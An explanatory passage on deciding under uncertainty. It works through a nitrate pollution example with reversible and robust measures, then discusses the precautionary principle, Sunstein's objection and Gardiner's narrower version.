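An agent may be able to estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true, but the people affected usually know more about the harms. So it is better to ask the agent for its estimate and supporting evidence than to ask it what to do. If it only recommends waiting, the user can't tell whether that advice is based on a low probability or a small harm.

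When the threshold is hard to estimate, a step that people can undo is safer than one they can't. Fencing cattle away from one stream for two summers costs little, and the farmers can take the fence down, whereas closing a farm is much harder to reverse. But waiting until the cause is certain before taking any measure could also do lasting damage, because nitrate that has reached the groundwater may stay there for decades.

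Another option is a measure that would work under more than one hypothesis. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the farms are the cause and a 20 percent chance that the vegetable grower is. A strip of trees along the bank would catch runoff from both. If it would remove two thirds of the excess nitrate in either case, it would remove 40 percent on average. New manure rules that would remove 90 percent if the farms are the cause, and nothing otherwise, would remove 36 percent on average. The trees are slightly better on average, and their chance of achieving nothing is 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for the manure rules.

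### The dispute over precaution

These calculations require probabilities, and sometimes nobody has good ones. One response is the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This fairly weak demand is consistent with the threshold rule, since the threshold can be far below certainty. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until someone proves it safe.

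The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions. For example, they would forbid both giving patients rentosertib outside the trial and withholding it. People with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis typically live for three to five years after diagnosis, so many of today's patients will die before the drug could be approved. For them, waiting is a serious and irreversible harm. But the drug can damage the liver, its benefit is uncertain, and if too many patients took it outside the trial, researchers might never find out whether it works.

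The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. He would guard against the worst outcome only when people have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome of the other options is unacceptable, and they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. This avoids Sunstein's objection in many cases, though people will still disagree about what is unacceptable. Bottled water for the babies meets all three conditions, because the parents don't know what is in their wells, the possible harm is grave, and they would save only a few dollars by using the well water. Closing the dairy farms on the present evidence would not meet all three, because the farmers could lose their livelihoods over a rise in nitrate that somebody else caused.
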